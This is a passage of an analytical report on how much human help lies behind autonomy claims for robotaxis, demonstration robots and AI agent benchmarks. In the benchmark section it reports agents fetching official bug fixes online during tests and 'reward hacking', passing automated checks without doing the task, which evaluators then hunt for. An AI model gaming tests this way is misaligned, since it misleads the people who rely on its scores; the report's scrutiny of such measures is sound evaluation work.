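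The staffing figures rule out a hidden driver for every car, since Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the time, or 43 for each agent on duty. They don't show how often the cars received help, because they don't show how busy the agents were. If each answer took 20 seconds of an agent's time and agents were never idle, they could give about 2.1 million answers a week, or one for every two miles driven. If they were idle 95% of the time, they would give about 106,000, or one for every 38 miles.

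These figures also don't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 4 million miles take about 267,000 hours. If each agent helps one car at a time, agents could be helping for up to 4.4% of that time, slightly above the top of Cruise's range. The true share is surely lower, but Waymo hasn't said by how much. A weekly average also wouldn't reveal a short spike in requests, such as when a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

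The calculation covers only remote assistance agents, not their supervisors, roadside crews or anyone else who keeps the cars running. It also does not factor in whether each answer was important.

### Whether the number of requests matters

Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance of the ADS". Its main reasons were that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

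The safety researcher Philip Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, has supported part of this view. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* quotes his argument that frequent calls may be a cost problem but not a safety problem, since the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely. In his view, the danger is a car that doesn't call when it can't work out what to do. A developer could cut its request rate by raising the threshold at which its cars ask for help, without making them any more capable. Cautious test drivers caused the same problem in California's disengagement counts.

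So a raw count is a poor measure by itself, but Waymo's own letter undermines the stronger claim that the count isn't material. Waymo attributes the falling rate to improvements in its automated driving system, which makes sense only if the rate carries some information about that system. Waymo also says that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress", which is hard to reconcile with the data being irrelevant to performance.

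The other reason would be stronger with figures on how often cars make requests. If cars settle 90% of requests themselves, people still answer one every ten miles when cars make one request per mile, but only one every 1,000 miles when cars make one per 100 miles. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan, which would have shown how often the requests mattered, but Waymo withheld that figure too.

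### The school bus in Austin

The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but a case in Texas gives some reason to doubt this. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so.

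The car then sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Neither a slow connection nor an agent without an American licence, the two explanations Markey's office asks about, seems likely to have caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and the car was standing still beside a stationary bus, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have changed little. The more worrying possibility is that the system worked as designed. Waymo says its ADS rejects unsafe paths based on what it can sense, such as an approaching cyclist. Here the agent instead gave false information about the part of the scene the ADS was uncertain about. To reject that answer, the ADS would have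 had to prioritise its own reading of the scene over the agent's, and it would have had little reason to request help if it were going to do that.

This case shows that an agent's answer can affect safety even when nobody touches the controls, which weakens the argument that requests are only about cost. A single case can't show how often cars reject bad advice. The agent's reply was also human help, because the car might well have stayed put without it. Even so, that stretch of East Oltorf Street counts toward the mileage total like any other driverless driving.

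Software faults, as well as bad advice, caused such incidents. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo described software that could let a stopped car start moving before a school bus had switched off its signals. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, two months before the Austin case. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is not yet public how many of those violations involved an agent's answer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

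### Monitors, recovery crews and police officers

Besides remote agents, a driverless car may have a safety monitor, an employee who rides along and can stop the car if necessary. Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with monitors in the front passenger seat. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, the company described the service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025 and did not mention the monitors.

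Tesla's practice has changed since then. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported Tesla's 3 September announcement that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July. Tesla calls these miles "unsupervised", meaning that nobody from the company was in the car, but the remote operators described in the March letter could still have helped or even driven.

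Removing monitors from the cars can also increase the amount of remote help, because problems a monitor could have handled, such as a blocked lane or a confused passenger, become requests to the control room. Markey's office notes that Motional's cars typically run with a person on board, so even if Motional published its request rate, comparing it with Waymo's would not be fair.

Roadside crews and remote drivers can replace each other. Tesla says driving a car remotely avoids the wait for a first responder or field worker to recover it manually. A company that forbids remote driving has to send someone instead, so its record will show no remote driving but possibly more call-outs.

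Remote agents also do work that is hard to classify. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A human driver would have been expected to call 911, but the call isn't part of the dynamic driving task. Directing the car to the kerb is remote assistance in the usual sense.

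Police and firefighters don't work for the robotaxi companies, and their help is the easiest to leave out when counting human interventions. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who climbed into a Waymo car at an emergency scene, switched off the automated driving system while in contact with the company, and drove the car into a parking garage. The episode took less than three minutes. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department wrote reports on more than 60 incidents involving Cruise or Waymo vehicles, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*. Some were fairly harmless, but in one, a Cruise car sat still for over six minutes near an ambulance carrying a patient.

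Sometimes the car drives well but the passenger needs help. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have woken him. No driving measure would count the firefighters' visit, but a measure of the whole taxi service probably should.

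The hardware can also limit who can help. On the day of its mileage announcement, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels or brake pedals onto the streets of Austin, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). A police officer can't get into one and drive it to a parking garage. If it stalls and advice doesn't get it moving, someone will have to drive it remotely or take it away.

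## Operators, resets and chosen footage in robot demonstrations

Most claims about robot autonomy reach the public as videos of a robot folding laundry or sorting parts, sometimes with a success rate. As with driverless cars, someone may have advised or steered the robot remotely. But robot makers don't file anything like the reports California requires for driverless cars, and the company that makes the video also chooses the room, the objects, and which attempt and footage to show.

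### Help that a video can hide

In full teleoperation, a person controls every movement. The operator often wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras, and moves its arms and hands by moving their own. Viewers can rarely detect this from footage alone. A visitor could test for it by cutting every connection to the robot. If the robot carries on with the job, nobody is steering it, but if it stops, it may have lost either its operator or a model running in a data centre.

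A person can also choose each step and leave the movements to the robot. The robot may have learned to open a dishwasher, lift a plate and close a door, while someone tells it by voice or button when to do each. The video then seems to show a robot doing a whole chore, although a person did the planning. Viewers can listen for spoken instructions if the clip has its original sound, but they can't hear or see a button press in the footage. They could tell whether the robot got one request or twelve only if the company published every instruction it received.

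Between attempts, a person usually has to restore the scene or the robot to a starting state, which is called a reset. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), which presents a system for automating this work, notes that in early benchmarks for real robots a person still prepared the scene before every attempt. A success after a reset is still real, but the robot did not have to deal with the results of its last failure. Viewers can look for continuous footage of several attempts in which the second starts wherever the first ended.

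The effect of placing objects in advance is harder to judge. A mug with its handle turned towards the gripper is easier to lift than one lying on its side, and a robot that has practised with the mug in one spot may fail if the mug is moved ten centimetres. A viewer can compare clips to see whether the objects ever change position, and a visitor can ask to move them. Fixed placement can also make comparisons fairer. *ScaleEvals* (2026), a study of automated robot testing, gave each of the five robot control programs it compared an identical starting scene so that none would have an easier setup.

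A company can also film many takes and show one. Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, managed to sweep rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. At that rate, and if attempts are independent, a film crew would have a 95% chance of at least one clean success in four takes:

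$$1 - (1 - 0.52)^4 \approx 0.95$$

A viewer who saw only the successful clip could not tell this robot from one that never fails. The viewer would need to know how many attempts it made, or to watch a live demonstration.

Sped-up footage is the easiest to detect, because viewers know how fast people walk, objects fall and clocks run. Cuts are also easy to spot, but it is hard to tell what they removed. *Google deepmind gemini 1 5 pro robot navigation*, a news article about an earlier Google robot, mentions "obvious cuts" in the company's videos after the robot acknowledges a request. A cut at that point may remove only a wait while the model works out a route, but it could equally remove a false start or somebody's help.

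Robotics companies often label their clips to answer such doubts. Each label covers only part of the problem:

| Label | What it excludes | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not teleoperated | A person moving the robot's limbs | A person choosing each step, resets, failed takes |
| Uncut | A rescue edited out of the clip | Teleoperation, failed takes beforehand, sped-up footage |
| Real time | Sped-up footage | Teleoperation, cuts, resets, failed takes |
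| Autonomous | Depends on the company's definition | Depends on the company's definition |

A clip with the first three labels is much better evidence than one with none, but it still shows a single attempt that the company chose.

### Tesla's Optimus robots

In October 2024, Tesla held an event near Los Angeles where its humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. PC Gamer reported that Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus "is not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them. The robots did appear live among the guests, which ruled out retakes and editing but not teleoperation.

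Staff elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Telecomlive's *Tesla’s optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*. Bloomberg's sources also said that the robots walked without external control. So the same robot walked autonomously but was at least partly teleoperated when interacting with guests, who could not see which of its actions were autonomous.

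Tesla had not advertised that humans were assisting its Optimus robots at the event, but at least one robot said so when asked. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes it as telling a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the company may have used operators because Musk asked late in the preparations for the robots to appear. If so, the event would be poor evidence of what Optimus could or could not do at the time.

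A year later Musk was more specific, describing a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated" and telling investors that nobody was controlling the robot when it did kung fu at a film premiere. These statements rule out an operator during the performance but leave open whether engineers built the routine beforehand from a recording of a human martial artist. If they did, the robot would have kept its balance by itself, but a person would have supplied the choreography.

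In December 2025, at a Tesla event in Miami, an Optimus robot handing out water bottles knocked some over, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator pulling off a headset. The gesture suggests an operator but doesn't prove there was one, because Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, and a robot that learns by imitating people could in principle have picked it up from them. Tesla did not immediately respond when *Fortune* asked for comment. Further study of the video can't settle the question, but a record of who was connected to the robot at that moment would.

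### 1X's home robot and its remote experts

The Californian robot maker 1X disclosed its use of human operators when it began selling NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. According to the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't yet know.

"Guide" is a mild word for what the experts do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that they wear virtual-reality headsets and teleoperate the robot at times the owner has chosen. The car industry would class guidance as remote assistance and this kind of teleoperation as remote driving. 1X's product page, *NEO*, also uses a soft term, saying that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot's actions.

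The product page also says that NEO "works autonomously by default". How much this default matters depends on how many chores the robot can do autonomously, and at launch that number seems to have been small. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, every task needed a remote operator, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. The launch statement lists simpler abilities for the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off lights. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

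An owner of 1X's NEO robot can check far more than someone watching a video of it. According to the technology site AiNews, the robot's ear rings change colour when a remote session is active, and the owner has to consent each time an expert connects. The lights would also help viewers if 1X kept them in frame and explained the colours. On its product page, 1X instead puts the word "Autonomous" beside clips of NEO walking to a person and putting away dishes. If the label is accurate, no expert was steering, but viewers still don't know how many times NEO tried to put away the dishes.

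1X could use its session records to measure NEO's autonomy as the share of chores the robot finishes without an expert. Owners can also steer NEO through an app and a headset, so 1X would have to decide whether their control counts as human intervention. If it counted only control by its own staff, a chore done entirely under the owner's control would look autonomous.

The operators' work can also be seen as the product. The Robot Report suggested that 1X sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely, provided the company is upfront about when someone is in control. For that business, privacy and the operators' pay would matter more than the share of chores the robot does without an operator.

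### Why a high success rate can hide a lot of help

A success rate is the share of attempts that end in the right result. Whether anyone helped along the way is a separate measurement, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety research on robot arms, gives a formula for each. With slightly simplified notation, they are:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \qquad\qquad \text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t}$$

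Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $T$ is the number of time steps in each, and $y_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded. The variable $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if an intervention was under way at step $t$ of that attempt, including when the robot stopped or asked for help. Because $m$ doesn't appear in the first formula, an attempt that a person rescued counts as much as one the robot completed alone.

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts of 60 seconds each and succeeds in 96. In 30 of the successes, a person spent three seconds nudging an object back into place. The success rate is 96%, and the intervention rate is 90 seconds out of 6,000, or 1.5%. Both numbers look excellent, but the robot succeeded without help in only 66 attempts. A second robot that succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts without any help would have a lower success rate, though most buyers would probably prefer it.

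Rules for real experiments allow small physical corrections by a person. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a study in which a language model controls a robot arm, separates three kinds of intervention. The first is a "small intervention", which a person makes after a mistake such as one that leaves an object lying on its side. The other two are emergency stops and protective stops, which the study allows for safety reasons. On most industrial arms, a person presses a button for an emergency stop, while the arm's own safety system triggers a protective stop. Separating the three is good practice because readers learn quite different things about the robot when a person sets a block upright than when an arm is stopped before it hits the table.

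The success rate and the intervention rate may also come from different stages of the work. *UniIntervene* (2026), which tests a way of training robot arms with fewer human corrections, reports that the method improved average success by 8.6% and cut interventions by 57% compared with an earlier method. The intervention rate measures the labour needed during training, when people corrected the arm with a hand controller. Because the two figures appear side by side, a reader could mistake the intervention rate for the amount of help the trained arm needs.

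A robot can have few interventions and still seldom succeed, if people let it fail. One way to address this is to count getting stuck as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot control model, has the robot repeat a task for a fixed period, typically an hour. If the robot doesn't finish a cycle within a time limit, the researchers record an intervention and reset it. They also record one whenever an operator ends an attempt and the robot needs outside help to recover.

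The result then depends on the time limit. A robot that never completed a cycle would collect 60 interventions in an hour with a one-minute limit, but only 12 with a five-minute limit. To guard against this, *Habilis-β* states the limit for each task and measures productivity, the work done per unit of time, alongside reliability, so this robot would score zero on productivity whatever the limit.

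### Figure's shifts at BMW

Three measured claims about real robots differ in how much a reader can learn from them about human help. They come from *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker Figure's account of an 11-month deployment; Google DeepMind's trial at Mercedes-Benz; and *AutoEval* (2025), a paper on testing robots without a person present.

| Claim | Task | Attempts | Who could step in | Did the count include rescues? |
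|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW | Load three metal parts onto a welding fixture | About 30,000 cycles, by division | A person, unspecified | Figure set a target of zero but published no count |
| Google DeepMind at Mercedes-Benz | Sort metal brackets into containers | Undisclosed | Not reported | Not reported |
| *AutoEval* | Open and close a drawer | 24 hours of repeated trials | A person on call | Yes, three |

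Figure's humanoid picked sheet-metal parts from racks or bins at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them on a fixture for other robots to weld. The company measured its performance against three targets. The robot had to complete each cycle in no more than 84 seconds, with 37 of those for loading. It had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift. It also had to work each shift with no interventions, which Figure defines as the times "a human must pause or reset the robot".

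These are well-chosen measures, and few companies state their definition of an intervention. But Figure published only its targets for accuracy and interventions, not the results. The results it gives are totals: more than 90,000 parts, 1,250 hours of running time and a contribution to over 30,000 cars. The company mentions "every intervention logged", so there were probably some, and it must know how many.

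At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84. The robot may have waited for the production line, but time lost to interventions would look the same in these totals.

The hours also come to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 240 cycles a shift if one robot worked at a time. The accuracy target would then allow two failed cycles in a shift. If a person had to pause the robot after each failure, the shift would meet the accuracy target but miss the intervention target. If the robot instead misplaced a part in ten cycles and carried on while a worker straightened each part on the fixture, accuracy would drop to about 96%, but the shift would still have zero interventions because nobody paused or reset the robot.

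Figure's definition also doesn't address repairs. The forearm failed more often than any other part, and replacing one is surely human help, but a mechanic who does it overnight doesn't pause a working robot, so the repair might not count as an intervention.

### 96% at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot company Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, placed loose metal brackets in designated containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

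A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The software therefore selected the next step, which a person might do with a button in another demonstration.

宋 (2026) points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 94.6% to 97.1%.

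It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) applies the figure to "pick-and-pack operations", which suggests one bracket at a time. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and each has a 96% chance of going in correctly. The chance of a fully correct container is then only 66%:

$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$$

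If the 96% referred to whole containers of ten instead, the success rate per bracket would be about 99.6%, which would make a big practical difference to a factory.

The published accounts don't explain what happened in the other 4%. The robot may have dropped the bracket and gone on to the next, or someone may have had to restart it. The accounts also don't explain whether an attempt in which a person corrected the robot could still count as a success. At Figure's 240 cycles a shift, 4% would be nearly ten failures. That is tolerable if the robot recovers by itself, but a factory that has to send someone over each time may decide it has gained little.

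Much of the human help came before the trial. According to 宋, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* describes how, in an earlier phase of the partnership, people taught Apollo robots specific Mercedes-Benz tasks by operating them remotely. A trial can be autonomous even if people operated the robot during training, but the 96% is a limited guide to results at another factory, which would probably need weeks of training of its own.

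The choice of task matters as much. The 96% figure covers only the bracket sorting. In Google DeepMind's other tests, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took a hanging cup down to a table in 75% and swept successfully in 52%, according to 智东西. All of these were large improvements on the previous model, which scored zero on both the toolbox and the sweeping.

### Robots that test themselves overnight

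*AutoEval* comes closest to fully reporting human help. Researchers comparing versions of a robot's control program normally have to watch hundreds of attempts and reset the scene after each one. *AutoEval* uses a second learned program to reset the scene. In one 24-hour test, the robot opened and closed a drawer under different versions of the control program, and people had to reset the scene or the robot three times.

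That is one intervention every 8 hours, although three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval runs from about one every 3 hours to one every 39 hours.

The paper goes on to estimate what the three resets cost. It assumes that each takes a person one minute, so a day of testing uses three minutes of human time, compared with about 16 hours for someone running the same trials by hand. It also allows for the time the robot stands idle until somebody comes, with a response time of 30 minutes by day and 8 hours at night, and arrives at about 19 hours of useful testing. The result makes sense if the night lasts eight hours and a robot that stops at a random point in it waits four hours on average:

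$$3 \times \left(\frac{16}{24} \times 0.5 + \frac{8}{24} \times 4\right) = 5 \text{ hours lost}$$

So three minutes of help came with an estimated five hours of waiting. Reporting only human time would omit the wait, and reporting only the number of interventions would omit both durations. The three minutes also exclude the work of building the system and teaching it to reset the drawer.

These three interventions measure the testing system, not the programs under test. If a program fails to open the drawer, *AutoEval* records a failure and automatically resets the scene for the next attempt without a person's help. A program that failed every time could therefore run all night without an intervention. This is the clearest case of the intervention rate differing from the failure rate, and the difference is intentional because the system is meant to measure how often each program fails.

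A drawer is easy to reset because it can only slide in and out. Longer tasks can go wrong in many more ways, so the system in *From Rollout to Reset* estimates what state a failed attempt has left the objects in and plans a reset from there.

*ScaleEvals* avoids resets altogether. The robot starts each attempt with the objects wherever the last one left them, and acrylic barriers keep them within its reach. The system also monitors the robot automatically, limits its speed and force, and lets people intervene remotely. Without the barriers, someone would have to pick up a cup that rolled off the table, and this would be logged as an intervention. Installing the barriers is human work done in advance to prevent such interventions, so a low count in this set-up would not carry over to a kitchen, where objects can roll out of reach.

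## Help built into agent benchmarks before and around the run

An agent benchmark is a set of prepared tasks, such as fixing a bug or changing a flight booking, that software agents attempt and a program scores. Most benchmarks forbid people to help during a run (First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, likewise bars people from supplying mathematical ideas). Every agent on these benchmarks therefore has an intervention count of zero, regardless of its ability. The human work happens before, between and after runs, as with the acrylic barriers that kept objects within a test robot's reach.

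An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model tools, instructions, retries and checks. People usually write the harness and often keep changing it while they test the agent.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from real bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets a copy of the project from before the developers fixed the bug. It edits the files and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

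Before the run, someone has to check whether a task still contains its answer and remove it. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) inspected task environments by hand and found that many still contained the project's later history, including the developers' fix. Removing that history raised no model's score and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 8.0 percentage points. Agents can also find the answer online. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) discarded their early runs with web access and cut the agents off from the network after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix in 71% of those trials. Copying a developer's fix gives an agent about as much human help as it could get, but it isn't counted as an intervention.

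Other preparation makes tasks easier. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) had people review and refine all 300 office and software tasks in *Harness-Bench*, checking that each was feasible and that the scoring matched the written requirements. Few employees get assignments that someone has already checked this way.

People also build the environment the agent works in and the connection between the agent and the scoring program. Zheng and colleagues ran the same model, GLM 5.1, in the same harness, OpenClaw, with a minimal version of that connection and a fuller one. The model solved 19.3% of 350 tasks with the minimal version and 71.2% with the fuller one. The minimal version made the model write out its changes in a strict text format, in which one wrong line number can make the whole answer unusable. Of its answers, 69.1% were unusable, and about 62% of the rest fixed the bug. The fuller version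 lets the model edit the files directly and then exports the changes itself. Correcting the line numbers by hand during the test would count as an intervention, but writing the export code in advance does not, even though it achieves much the same thing.

Staff also tune the harness before the main run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the evaluation group publishes its main results, describes how staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which they use to choose a harness and tweak it to deal with "spurious failures". They then run the larger set of tasks that determines the result. If the two sets weren't separate, staff could adjust the harness until it suited the test.

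METR then launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. Staff restart runs when the computing infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs would in theory take a day.

Restarting a run after a server failure seems fair because the agent didn't cause it, but someone has to decide which failures were the server's fault. Liu and Han exclude trials lost to infrastructure faults and count those in which the agent ran out of time or steps, most of which fail. One of their results therefore covers 43 tasks instead of 45, with 19 successes. The exclusion makes little difference here (44% instead of 42% if both missing tasks would have failed), but the rule could inflate the score of an agent that often crashes its own machine, if its testers mistook the crashes for infrastructure faults.

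Finally, people have to check the scores. Automated tests do most of the grading, but an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Grading doesn't help the agent finish the task, but anyone using the agent for real work would need to do similar checking, and the benchmark's autonomy figure doesn't include that work.

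### One attempt, any of three, all of three

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of completing a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, distinguishes two ways of scoring $k$ attempts, pass@k and pass^k:

| What counts as success | Formula | With $p$ = 60% and $k$ = 3 |
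|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | $p$ | 60% |
| At least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (pass@k) | $1-(1-p)^k$ | 93.6% |
| All $k$ attempts succeed (pass^k) | $p^k$ | 21.6% |

The same agent could therefore be reported as 93.6% successful under pass@k or about 22% successful under pass^k. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k because a company that uses an agent to answer customers needs it to be right every time. Pass@k suits work such as coding, where tests can pick out the attempt that succeeded. It becomes misleading when no such test exists outside the benchmark. If a person has to read three drafts and choose the good one, the 93.6% includes that person's work.

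Researchers don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average over tasks. If four of six runs on a task succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of $k = 3$ runs succeeds is 100%, because only two runs failed, and the estimated chance that all three succeed is 20%. *T1-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark for conversational agents, reports both measures with $k = 3$.

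The overall success rate is also not enough to calculate these measures, because an agent's chance of success varies by task. METR reports that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%. With three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task. It would succeed on all three attempts on 37.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for the other agent. Retries help only on tasks where the outcome varies, so they can raise the success rate much less than the simple formula suggests.

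### What METR's hours measure

METR's time horizon may be the best-known autonomy figure for AI agents. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. People often take it to mean how long a model can work alone, but METR says that reading is wrong.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ hours is

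$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6 and a success rate of about 74% on two-hour tasks. Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it will care more about the 70 minutes than the 12 hours.

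Neither number measures how long Claude Opus 4.6 ran. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish running times because they depend on the provider and the set-up.

People provide most of the help when they design the tasks. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, so that the agent and the human professionals start with the same information. In most jobs, that information is scattered across old conversations and colleagues' memories, and somebody has to collect it before an agent can begin. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not of someone who already knows the project. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automated tests.

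Models are also nearing the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, a warning it added in May 2026 along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates below that limit are still rough. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 4.9 hours has a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results are becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis, and that correcting one mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

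METR chooses a harness for each model, which further complicates the trend over time. When it moved to its current set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others, such as GPT-2, would have needed significant changes to the harness before they could use tools. So each point on the trend reflects both a model and the harness that METR's staff selected or adapted for it.

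### When another model plays the user

Some tasks require a conversation. For example, an agent that changes airline bookings has to find out what the customer wants. In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, another language model simulates the customer, with instructions about the customer's goal. No human takes part in the run, but the agent depends on answers that a person would give in real life.

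Checks of these simulated users have found few clear mistakes. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a newer benchmark in the family, two people with customer-service expertise examined 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made an error that could have prevented success. But a simulated customer can follow its instructions and still be easier to deal with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that users caused 62.2% of failures in conversations with real people, whereas the agent was more often the cause in simulated conversations.

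A simulated user can also do part of the agent's job. *ARGUS* (2026) describes conversations that end in the right result only because the simulated user took a shortcut, against its instructions. In the worst combination of simulator and model, the rate of these false successes was 64.7%. They are less common when a strong model plays the user, so the choice of that model affects how far readers can trust the agent's score.

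In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the agent can ask its user for help when it is stuck. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the task-completion score was 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. The paper describes this variation as minimal, and its researchers found only four wrong answers among the 312 they checked. Still, a better-informed or clearer user seems to raise the score by up to about five points.

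Whether a simulated user's answers are equivalent to human help depends on the job. A customer who states a travel date is taking part in the service, not intervening. An agent that gets stuck and asks its user what to do is much closer to a driverless car sending a question to remote assistance. When a benchmark replaces the person with a model, the agent looks equally autonomous in both cases.

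### Gemini's two games of Pokémon

A harness can also change during a run. On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, an adventure game for the Game Boy. The model finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It had trouble reading the screen, so Zhang's harness supplemented the images with a text description drawn from the game's memory. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and the model played about as well without them.

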